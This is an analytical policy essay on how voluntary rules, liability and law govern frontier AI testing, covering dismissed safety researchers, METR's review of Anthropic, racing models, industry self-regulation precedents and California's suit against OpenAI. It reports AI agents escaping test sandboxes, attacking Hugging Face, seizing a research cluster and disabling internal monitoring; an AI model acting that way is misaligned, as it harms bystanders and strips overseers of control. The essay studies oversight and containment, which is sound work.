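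OpenAI apparently gave the researchers different reasons. Korbak says OpenAI told him in person, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the reason she was given was that she had opened an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, she had asked IT to remove it, and when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes.

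Balesni worked on keeping models' reasoning readable to monitors. In the letter, the three wrote that he had checked with his managers throughout and removed sensitive details before sharing material. They also denied leaking to The Information, a news outlet that had reported concerns about how well OpenAI could monitor Astra.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) notes that nobody outside the company appears to have examined the evidence. Outsiders therefore can't tell who is right. A company can have good reasons to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, and it may be unable to discuss the details. But the researchers wrote that OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation. If so, an employee could have followed the team's custom and still broken a rule that was written down later.

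Whoever is right, an employee who sees METR's main contact lose his job, with no public explanation of what he did wrong, has a reason to tell the next assessor as little as possible. The researchers wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much less access. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR six weeks later. The November rules on approved contacts might make employees safer, because they know which conversations the company permits, but an assessor hears less from employees who are not approved contacts.

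### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

On 20 October 2026, METR published a *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, an outside review that drew on the company's private evidence. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this claim was correct.

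METR agreed mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, not because it trusted Anthropic's safeguards or its alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

Anthropic's conclusion may therefore be right for July but unreliable for the next model. If the case for low risk depends on what a model can't do, each gain in ability weakens that case, and the company would need better safeguards or better evidence instead.

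METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A researcher scoring Anthropic from its published report would probably have graded the monitoring too generously. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting METR see the examples and publish its criticism.

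## Why do voluntary rules hold in some industries and fail in others?

No law required Anthropic to show METR the evidence behind its risk report, and the company could refuse next time. Whether a company follows a voluntary rule depends largely on what it gains and loses by doing so.

Suppose a rule tells laboratories to have a second team check every sandbox before a dangerous test. Following the rule costs a laboratory *c*. The check lowers the probability of an accident by *q*, and an accident would do *H* worth of harm, of which the laboratory itself would bear only a share *s*. If the laboratory skips the check, somebody finds out with probability *p*, and the laboratory then loses *L* in contracts, fines or reputation. Complying pays if

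*s·q·H + p·L ≥ c*

The first term is the laboratory's own share of the harm it prevents, and the second is the penalty it can expect to avoid.

In a hypothetical case, a voluntary rule requires a laboratory to run a check that costs $2 million and removes a 1% chance of a $500 million accident. The check saves society $5 million on average, but the laboratory would bear only 10% of the damage, so its share of that saving is $0.5 million. If breaking the rule carries a 5% chance of being caught and losing $10 million, complying saves the laboratory another $0.5 million on average. Complying would therefore cost it $2 million and save it $1 million, so it breaks the rule, although society would be better off if it complied.

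With a 20% chance of getting caught, the laboratory gains $2.5 million by complying, so it does the check. Complying becomes worthwhile at a 15% chance. If the chance were 5%, outsiders could still get the laboratory to do the check by raising the penalty to $30 million or making it bear 30% of the damage.

The inequality assumes that the laboratory estimates the risk accurately. A laboratory that is wrongly confident in its sandbox, as OpenAI and Anthropic were in 2026, will set *q* close to zero and see little point in the check, even if it would have to pay for all the damage. Detection and penalties still work on such a laboratory because they don't depend on its opinion of the sandbox.

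Now suppose there is a rival. The check delays a release by two weeks, the rival has a 30% chance of releasing first in that time, and coming second costs $20 million in lost business. That adds $6 million to the expected cost of the check, bringing it to $8 million. A 20% chance of detection is no longer enough, and it would have to be 75%.

Most of that extra $6 million is business that the rival would gain, so the check costs society only about $2 million. If both laboratories have to do the check, neither falls behind, and each pays only about $2 million. A laboratory can therefore sincerely support a rule for everyone and still refuse to follow it alone.

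### A model of racing laboratories

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) applies this reasoning to the whole industry. In Gan's model, three identical laboratories each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making their AI systems more capable. The model covers the period between an AI that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all three stand to gain. If there is no catastrophe, a laboratory that reaches the end of this period early has better odds of winning a commercial prize, and a one-year lead over a rival multiplies its odds against that rival by 2.5.

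Slowing down gives safety research more time, which lowers the danger. Gan calculates how much one extra month must lower the total hazard before a laboratory will accept the delay:

*N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π*

Here *N* is the number of laboratories, *r* is the monthly discount rate (how much less a payoff is worth if it comes a month later), *κ* is how strongly an early arrival affects the prize, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. With *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25%, *κ* = 7.5% and *π* = 0.5, the hurdle is about 8.3% a month. An industry that set one pace for every laboratory would accept the delay at a hurdle of 0.25%. The hurdle is higher when laboratories race because each counts only a third of the danger it creates, and because being early takes the prize from the others.

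The laboratories therefore race through the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule would lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to 6%. If one laboratory alone slowed to that pace, its rivals would reduce the share of their computing power used for research from 50% to 35%, and the chance would fall only to 57%.

Gan concludes that the White House Accord will not slow the race, because it includes no limit on speed and no penalties. If its audits led every laboratory to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the laboratories would also put more into capability research, and the risk would fall from 75% to about 54%. A common rule with the same share for safety would reduce the risk to 4%, but a fall to 54% would still be a large improvement for a voluntary agreement.

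These figures depend heavily on what Gan put into the model:

- The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan presents them as illustrations. Starting from a 25% risk, the hurdle is only 1.7% a month, and a common rule lowers the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69.
- Gan assumed that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research, and then chose the value of *κ* that would make them do so. The model therefore can't provide independent evidence that competition for the prize is the main cause of the race.
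- Safety research has to make later models safer. If it taught the laboratories nothing, delay would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow them down.
- Each laboratory picks one level of research and keeps to it, and income from customers along the way doesn't count. Real companies can watch each other and respond, and they may be happy to sell an existing model for longer.

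The model also deals with the pace of research over years, whereas sealing a sandbox may take days. Competition should therefore put less pressure on containment rules than on rules that delay a release. The companies' conduct in 2026 fits this. Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their isolation within months of the incidents, but Apollo got only three days with Astra.

### Responsible Care

Some of the best evidence on what companies do after signing up to voluntary rules comes from the chemical industry. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls found that the American public blamed the whole industry, and in 1989 its main trade association created the Responsible Care programme. Every member had to adopt six codes with more than 100 management practices, covering areas such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning.

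The codes required companies to have a programme for reducing pollution, but didn't specify how much to reduce it. Companies assessed their own progress once a year. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so at the time of King and Lenox's 2000 study, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

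King and Lenox used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996. They gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members of the programme. After 1990, members cut their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, so they were cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, but more confident that it had not helped.

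One explanation is that membership helped hide poor performance. A company could point to the programme when critics complained, and outsiders found it harder to tell good companies from bad ones. The rest of the industry did speed up its reductions after 1990, perhaps because critics turned their attention to companies outside the programme.

A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), found a worse result. It followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and, after adjusting for companies' choice of whether to join, estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing roughly four years of progress.

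The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), estimated in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* that membership in the programme prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69%. This evidence is weaker than the percentage suggests. Members had more accidents than non-members, 1.59 against 1.12 per 100 plants a year, so the benefit appears only after a statistical correction for which companies joined. The main estimate is significant only at the 10% level, and a simpler method of matching similar plants gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents.

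If both findings are right, the same companies, under the same codes, improved on accidents but not on pollution. In their slides *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute this difference to the companies' incentives. An accident injures a company's own workers and raises its liability and insurance costs, and managers can prevent many accidents simply by being more attentive. Cutting pollution often requires expensive new equipment, and the benefit goes mainly to other people. In the inequality, *s* is high for accidents and low for pollution.

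A model that escapes from a test can harm both the laboratory testing it and outsiders. OpenAI's agents took over one of its own research clusters, which gave the company a selfish reason to fix its sandboxes. But the other victims in 2026 were mostly strangers. A laboratory will probably do more to protect its own computers from a tested model than to protect a volunteer on GitHub.

From 2005, the chemical industry tried to add the missing check by requiring independent auditors to certify every member. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared 821 plants before and after the change and found no discernible effect on emissions. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, which covers 1,460 facilities, found no significant effect on accidents either.

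A likely reason is that companies had to show auditors that they had a system for setting and reviewing their goals, but did not have to reach any particular level of pollution. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), an earlier draft of the emissions study, describes these requirements.

The companies that signed the Accord could easily repeat this mistake. An auditor who confirms that a laboratory has a safety team and a written procedure does much the same job as the chemical industry's certifiers. It would be more useful for the auditor to try to reach the internet from a test machine.

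### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear operators also made rules for themselves after a disaster, apparently with much more success. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. In *Hostages of Each Other*, which draws on more than 100 interviews, Rees credits INPO with a major part in transforming nuclear safety. The title refers to the operators' belief that a disaster at one plant would damage them all.

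INPO's inspection teams include experienced staff from other companies' plants, and each plant gets a numerical grade. The reports are confidential, but the companies' chief executives see the plants ranked from best to worst in a closed session each year, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. According to a presentation on the website of CSIS, a Washington think tank, a plant's rating also affects its insurance, and INPO can take a problem to a company's board or press the company to shut a plant down. Some members challenged INPO's authority for the first five years, and the industry responded by giving it more authority.

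INPO could also turn to a regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which King and Lenox, quoting Rees, call a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They report that INPO twice passed its assessment to the commission, which could then conduct its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown.

Insurance may have strengthened the operators' interest in one another's safety. Devanney, a blogger critical of the commission, argues that American liability law made the operators each other's insurers, and that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance. If so, expulsion would have been a serious threat.

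INPO's success is harder to measure than Responsible Care's failure. Every American nuclear utility joined, so researchers have no non-members to compare them with, and government regulation became stricter in the same years. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces whatever safety culture the industry had to the protest movements that opposed new plants, and links the later improvement to regulation and enforcement. Rees's interviews are good evidence of how INPO pressured its members, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from INPO rather than the regulator.

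Even INPO's supporters doubt that other industries can easily copy it. Ellis (2015), who used to run the institute, pointed out in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* that utilities served separate regions and competed less than most companies. They also used nearly identical technology and had no trade secrets to protect from inspectors. In Gan's terms, utilities were not in a race, so one that closed a reactor for repairs lost money but did not fall behind competitors.

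The oil industry considered the idea after the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers in 2010. Bill Reilly, who co-chaired the presidential commission on the disaster, favoured a body like INPO "very strongly backed by a regulatory authority", according to Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010). In *Changing Business as Usual*, the commission's report found that the industry would not reduce the risk of accidents enough without effective government oversight, but that oversight alone could not reduce it as far as possible.

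BP also shows how a company can look safe by measuring the wrong thing. It reported injuries and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999, but investigators found that it had focused on workers' slips and sprains and neglected the hazards that cause explosions. An AI laboratory could likewise report thousands of tests of what its models say to users while nobody checks the network around its hacking exercises.

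### How frontier testing compares

Most AI soft law looks more like early Responsible Care than like INPO. Gutierrez and Marchant collected 634 programmes published between 2001 and 2019, and report in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* that about 30% publicly mention any enforcement or implementation mechanism. That figure overstates enforcement, because staff training or an internal committee counts as a mechanism. In *Soft law 2.0*, they classify 79% of the programmes as principles, recommendations or strategies, and only 2.5% as certification or similar voluntary schemes.

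The survey ended before companies began publishing frontier safety frameworks. These frameworks do better by the survey's measure, since all twelve that METR compared include some oversight of whether the company follows them. But the chemical companies also had a form of oversight, in which each company graded itself.

Andrew King, who worked on the Responsible Care study, later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on pressure from outside groups or the threat of regulation, judge compliance impartially, and have a forum for changing the rules. In the nuclear case, the programme also had a small membership, and its members shared a reputation and competed little.

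| Condition | Nuclear operators | Chemical companies before 2005 | Frontier testing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few members | 26 | About 180 | Six companies in the Accord, but many developers and evaluators outside it |
| Shared reputation | Strong | Strong | Partial |
| Inspection | Expert teams and numerical grades | Companies assessed themselves | Limited pilots at OpenAI; Accord auditors due by the end of the month |
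| Threat of exclusion or law | Insurers and a regulator | Expulsion, never used | Real for evaluators, weak for developers |
| Little gain from being first | Yes | No | No |

Of the conditions that help voluntary rules hold, frontier testing best meets the need for a small number of participants. A handful of companies can meet in one room and notice if one is missing. In Gan's main version of the model, having fewer competitors also slows the race, and the risk of catastrophe is 53% with two laboratories and 81% with four. But a group of American developers would leave out the Chinese companies behind some of the best downloadable models. It could also leave out evaluators such as Irregular, whose environments caused several of the 2026 incidents. The oil commission found the same weakness in offshore drilling, where BP's contractors made many of the critical mistakes, and concluded that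 a safety culture has to include contractors.

A shared reputation is a less reliable reason for AI companies to follow voluntary rules. Nuclear operators believed that one bad accident could put them all out of business, but a customer who loses trust in one AI company can switch to another, so one company's accident may even benefit its rivals. California sued OpenAI, not the whole industry, over OpenAI's escaped agents. A larger disaster might change this, but until then each company has more reason to appear safer than its rivals than to help them improve their safety.

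The chemical companies shared a reputation, but that wasn't enough to make their voluntary rules hold. King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect its members' image by working on public opinion instead of the underlying problem. Fishermen who overfish eventually run out of fish, whatever the public thinks of them, but an industry with good publicity may be able to keep polluting. AI companies could also come to rely on publicity unless outsiders can see what happens in their tests.

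Inspection by competitors worked for nuclear plants, but it would be difficult here because it could expose proprietary information. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* noted the same worry among oil companies. OpenAI would be very unlikely to let Anthropic's engineers examine an unreleased model. But an inspector can check whether a test machine is connected to the internet without learning how the developer trained the model on it. The oil commission made this principle a chapter title, "Safety is not proprietary." A joint inspectorate that looked only at containment would need to see far fewer secrets than the assessors embedded at OpenAI do, and it could start with the practices that Anthropic and AISI have already published.

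The threat behind these voluntary rules is their weakest part. A developer can deny a careless evaluator access to its next model, but nobody can impose a similar penalty on a careless developer. Expelling a company from the Frontier Model Forum would embarrass the company but not stop its tests, and the Accord has no penalties. According to Gan, the Accord's text includes the statement that it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time. This is a mild threat, which a company can discount if it expects the government to stay friendly.

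A voluntary rule on sealed sandboxes has a fair chance of holding because it is inexpensive, easy to inspect and partly in the laboratories' own interest. A rule that gives outside testers two months with every new model is much less likely to hold, because it would delay releases and each company would have to trust its rivals to wait as well.

### What voluntary rules do well

The strongest argument for soft rules is speed. Anthropic had new rules for outside testers about a month after it disclosed its first incidents. The chemical industry's history suggests how long legislation can take. According to the 2013 draft by Vidovic and colleagues, laws and regulations covered 13% of Responsible Care's original activities in 1988 and 75% in 2002. The industry had therefore written down many of these practices up to 14 years before the law required them. A company that wanted to act early could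 work from the written practices, though the figures don't show that companies followed them in the meantime or that lawmakers copied them.

People who do the work also tend to know where it goes wrong. INPO hires experienced staff, and the regulator has endorsed some of its programmes, which suggests that the regulator found the industry's expertise useful. In AI, the people who understand how an agent escapes a sandbox mostly work for developers, evaluators and a few government institutes. A legislature that drafted containment rules without their help might well ban the wrong thing, as critics fear the American government has done in biology.

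Soft rules are also easier to revise. A law based on AISI's old judgement about internet access would have been out of date by July too, but AISI could change its own rule within weeks, without waiting for Parliament. Gutierrez and Marchant add that soft rules can apply across borders, which is useful when a British institute tests an American company's model and a mistake could affect people anywhere.

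A company that can revise its own rules can also weaken them when they become burdensome, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with parts of their frameworks. Revision is much less worrying when someone outside the company has to approve it. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations consults the industry on its standards but makes the final decision, so a single operator can't lower a standard to suit its own plant. Frontier AI developers still write, interpret and amend most of their own testing rules.

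## How do voluntary testing rules gain legal force?

Frontier developers can change most of their own testing rules, but by late 2026 some laws could make a company's published promises legally binding. Others let a court judge a company against the rest of its industry, or gave a government a way to punish a company that displeased it.

Ordinary criminal law also covers some of the harm a test can do. US federal law makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, directs the Attorney General to prioritise such cases when they involve the use of AI. But a tester who believed the sandbox was sealed did not intend to attack anyone, so these laws suit deliberate misuse better than careless testing.

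### European law mostly begins at release

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, applies to companies anywhere in the world if their systems operate in or target the European market. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (Wernick and Meding, 2026) describes two exemptions for research. One covers AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The other covers research, testing and development of any AI system or model before it goes on the market or into service.

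The second exemption matters more to frontier developers because it covers most of what a company does with a model before release. The Act generally does not govern how a laboratory tests an unreleased model, even when the test is dangerous.

The exemption for scientific research may protect university researchers less than they expect. Wernick and Meding argue that uploading a model to a platform such as GitHub or Hugging Face may count as placing it on the market, even if the download is free. A team that lost its exemption this way could face the same duties as a large company, and fines of up to €15 million for breaking the rules on high-risk systems. A team could also lose the exemption by working with a company, since its research might no longer be purely scientific.

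This is a legal interpretation that depends heavily on the meaning of "commercial activity", which Wernick and Meding concede is unclear. If they are right, the Act discourages researchers from sharing code and models, because a team that keeps everything private faces less legal risk. NeurIPS encourages such sharing so that others can check researchers' work. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) has made compliance with the Act part of its research ethics policy, so a European law now affects researchers outside Europe through a soft norm.

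The Act's exemption for testing before release does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Separate rules apply when a company tests a high-risk system outside a laboratory, for example by trying a recruitment tool on real applicants. The company needs an approved plan and, in most cases, the informed consent of the people involved. It must be able to reverse the system's decisions. The trial can normally last up to six months and be extended once.

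Protections like these would have helped bystanders in 2026, but the rules suit product trials better than hacking exercises. They assume that the company has chosen to test in the real world and knows who will take part. OpenAI and Irregular did not plan for their agents to reach strangers, so they could not have asked those people for consent beforehand. AISI did choose an open connection, but it was not testing a product, and it is a British body outside the EU.

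The Act puts separate duties on providers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, meaning models powerful enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider must test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. A voluntary code of practice sets out the details, and it gains legal weight because a company can follow it to show that it complies with the law.

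These duties fall on companies that put a model on the European market, so they might not have applied to the research model that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face, which was never meant for release. They also concentrate on finding a model's dangers and preventing its theft, rather than on containing it during a test.

### California makes companies follow their own frameworks

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. This makes part of the Seoul commitments a legal duty.

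As passed, SB 53 applies this duty to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Each company still writes its own framework, so it largely sets the standard it must legally meet.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a multi-author report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reviews California's law a year after it passed. It finds that risks that were hypothetical in 2025, such as models breaking into outside databases, have become "serious, documented concerns". New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The report defends California's approach of trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the power to check their claims.

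The report also identifies weaknesses. California needs more people and organisations able to evaluate models, and it must ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents. It must still decide which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort through incident reports. The law also needs to address AI that automates AI research.

The report is mainly a guide to implementing SB 53, which it describes as an experiment that can provide evidence for later policy. It therefore gives little reason to conclude that the law has already made tests safer. Some of the people who worked on the report have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the California office that receives incident reports. They know the subject well, but several now have a stake in how the law works.

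Whether a developer must report an incident depends on how the law defines one. The version that passed requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can also count, if this shows a much greater risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI might not have had to report it under the loss-of-control test.

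The fines may also be too small to change a company's decision. In the previous section's hypothetical case, checking a sandbox cost a laboratory $2 million and saved it $0.5 million in expected damage. A $1 million fine would not make the check worthwhile even if the state caught every breach. Fines for several violations at once, or the bad publicity that follows a lawsuit, might make it worthwhile.

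### Custom as evidence of reasonable care

A soft norm can also gain legal force without a new statute. In many legal systems, a person who injures somebody by failing to take reasonable care can be liable for *negligence*. American courts treat an industry's custom as evidence of what is reasonable, but not as conclusive proof. A company therefore has a good argument that it was careful if it followed common practice, and looks careless if it ignored a common precaution.

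The classic case is *The T.J. Hooper*, which an American appeals court decided in 1932. The crews of two tugs had no working radios, so they missed the weather warnings and lost the barges they were towing in a storm. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand found these owners at fault. He reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution.

Before August 2026, an evaluator that left internet access open could have defended itself by citing AISI's statement that this was common practice. Since then, Anthropic and AISI have published stricter practices. If another evaluator fails to check its sandbox and someone suffers a loss, the victim's lawyers can cite those documents. Anthropic's practices could therefore affect the liability of a company that never agreed to them.

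Hand later wrote that a person is negligent to skip a precaution if it costs less than the expected harm it would prevent, which is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. In the sandbox example, the check costs $2 million and prevents an expected $5 million of harm, so skipping it would be negligent. A court would count harm to everyone, not only the share the laboratory bears. Liability can therefore correct the laboratory's incentive, provided that victims sue and win.

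Claimants may find it hard to win a lawsuit over a frontier test. They normally have to show real damage, and the volunteer in AISI's test avoided any by refusing the malicious code. Two of the organisations that Claude entered noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Judges would also have to decide how much weight to give practices that were only a few months old, and nobody yet knows how they would treat such a test.

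### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents, in the first major legal test of how a laboratory conducts its experiments. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and that it did not follow its own internal policies.

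The state also alleges that OpenAI misled the public with assurances about secure sandboxes and constant oversight. It says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

The case rests on California's Unfair Competition Law and on *public nuisance*, an old legal claim against conduct that endangers the community. The complaint's first page cites two laws, neither of which is SB 53. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants a court to stop unlawful practices, return money that people lost and impose penalties of $2,500 for each violation. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices.

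OpenAI told Boone that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found. The company pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards, and said it would keep working with the Attorney General.

The state makes these allegations on "information and belief". A court still has to decide whether OpenAI's assurances were misleading, whether it broke its own policies, and whether careless testing of an AI model can be a public nuisance. The ruling on public nuisance could matter most to other laboratories, because it would apply whether or not they had made any promises.

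The size of any penalty is just as uncertain. The penalties would come to $200,000 for each defendant, which is trivial for OpenAI, if a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation, but $2.5 billion if it counted a million misled customers separately. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could have more effect than either penalty, especially if the court appointed someone to check compliance.

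Neither claim requires the court to decide what a reasonable tester would have done, so the case may have little bearing on custom. But OpenAI's comment that every major laboratory has had the same problem resembles the tug owners' defence that hardly anyone carried a radio. The comment is a fair complaint about selective enforcement but weaker evidence that OpenAI was careful.

The claim about misleading assurances bears more clearly on voluntary commitments, because the state can sue over OpenAI's promises about testing if they deceived people, including those no law required it to make. Specific promises are easier to prove false, so a cautious company lawyer would prefer vague wording like xAI's to a firm promise like Meta's. SB 53 limits this option by requiring large developers to publish a framework, although a vague one may satisfy the law until California settles how much detail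 it expects.

### Government pressure without a licensing law

An executive order of 2 June 2026 gave the American government influence over frontier testing without a new law. It asked officials to design a voluntary framework within 60 days, under which a developer could ask whether its model was a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes that designation using classified tests of hacking ability. The developer could then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could help choose those partners.

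The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes this as the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before deployment. The order requires protections for developers' secrets but does not mention protections for people outside a test.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered even its own foreign employees. Anthropic could comply only by switching the models off for every customer. It believed the government was concerned about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, but considered the bypass minor. Access returned on 1 July.

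The department used a power meant for controlling exports. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that officials can send a company a private letter requiring it to get a licence before exporting something. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. But a customer who types a question into Fable never receives the model itself, and the government has generally treated cloud computing as a service that these rules do not cover. The essay therefore calls the directive's legal basis "novel and uncertain". A company challenged the directive in court on 23 June.

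On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. OpenAI said it did not want this kind of access process to become "the long-term default", according to the risk analysts RANE (2026). On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

Critics across the political spectrum call this licensing in practice. The left-leaning Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches the same conclusion. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst kind of licensing, because the government acted after release and without agreed thresholds.

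The administration's order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Just Security, a law and policy journal, adds that the president could not lawfully have created such a system without a supporting statute. The framework that followed is also voluntary, according to a White House official quoted in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

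A developer would now be reckless to refuse a government request, as the critics say. But Anthropic is a poor example of a company punished for refusing to take part, because the framework did not exist at the time and the company had already worked with the government to test Fable's safeguards before launch. Developers may even have learned from the episode that early cooperation offers little protection.

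The framework is also difficult to assess because the government has kept it secret. It was ready by early August, but Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) in October that outsiders still did not know which models it covered. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two sources are not independent. Secrecy also limits any guidance on isolating a model to evaluators who have seen the framework, whereas a published standard could guide all of them.

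Secrecy could also affect foreign evaluators. Taken literally, the June directive would have barred AISI's British staff from testing the two Claude models. Conner asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. No public evidence connects the framework to AISI's reported loss of access in September.

### What the law does to the norms

The best evidence that a legal threat changes behaviour is OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6, two weeks after the action against Anthropic. But OpenAI was responding to a request and may have agreed to it without the threat. The case also concerns when a company releases a model, which officials can easily observe, so it is much weaker evidence that a threat would make a laboratory check its sandboxes.

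Anthropic and AISI tightened their isolation before any government sued over the incidents. OpenAI published its new rules two days after California filed its suit, but it could not have built the systems behind them in that time. The state's investigation may have influenced OpenAI earlier, but public fear and embarrassment could explain the changes just as well. Legal penalties would matter more in a few years if the fear and embarrassment faded while monitoring still cost as much.

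Those penalties could make companies less candid. California's complaint uses OpenAI's admission of more than 80 incidents against the company, and Boone reports that the state also cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring. A lawyer at another laboratory could reasonably conclude that publishing less is safer. If OpenAI withheld details, as the state alleges, it may already have done so for this reason, but a company can also withhold information because it is confidential or because it expects a lawsuit anyway.

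The record so far doesn't show companies in general becoming less open. Anthropic disclosed its incidents in July and September, after the government had forced it to withdraw two models. On the day of California's suit, OpenAI announced agreements that let four outside organisations study its models. Three weeks is too short to judge the suit's effect, and incidents that companies decide not to disclose would be hard to count.

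Lawmakers can reduce this risk by separating reports from punishment. SB 53, as passed, keeps incident reports out of the state's public records. Lawmakers could also reduce penalties for companies that report promptly and increase them for concealment. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that voluntary reporting has proved insufficient and wants compulsory reporting, with the power to investigate. Google's silence until a newspaper approached it supports that view. Compulsory reporting also makes candor less damaging to a company, because its rivals must report their incidents too.

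Law could also lock in today's practices before anyone knows whether they are good. AEI, a free-market think tank, argues that industry standards adapt with experience, while government licensing tends to become rigid and protect established companies. There is no direct evidence for this in frontier testing, because no country has had a detailed containment law long enough for anyone to study. The closest evidence comes from the research exemptions in the EU's AI Act. According to Wernick and Meding, lawmakers did not examine the Act's effect on academic research, and researchers must now work around wording that poorly suits the way they publish.

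SB 53 largely avoids this problem because companies can update their own frameworks, but they can also use those updates to weaken their promises. A legislature could instead require a result and let companies choose the method. For example, a law might require a laboratory to prove before each dangerous test that the model cannot reach outsiders without permission, and to stop the test if it does. Engineers could change how they meet that requirement, but the company could not drop it when a rival was about to release first.
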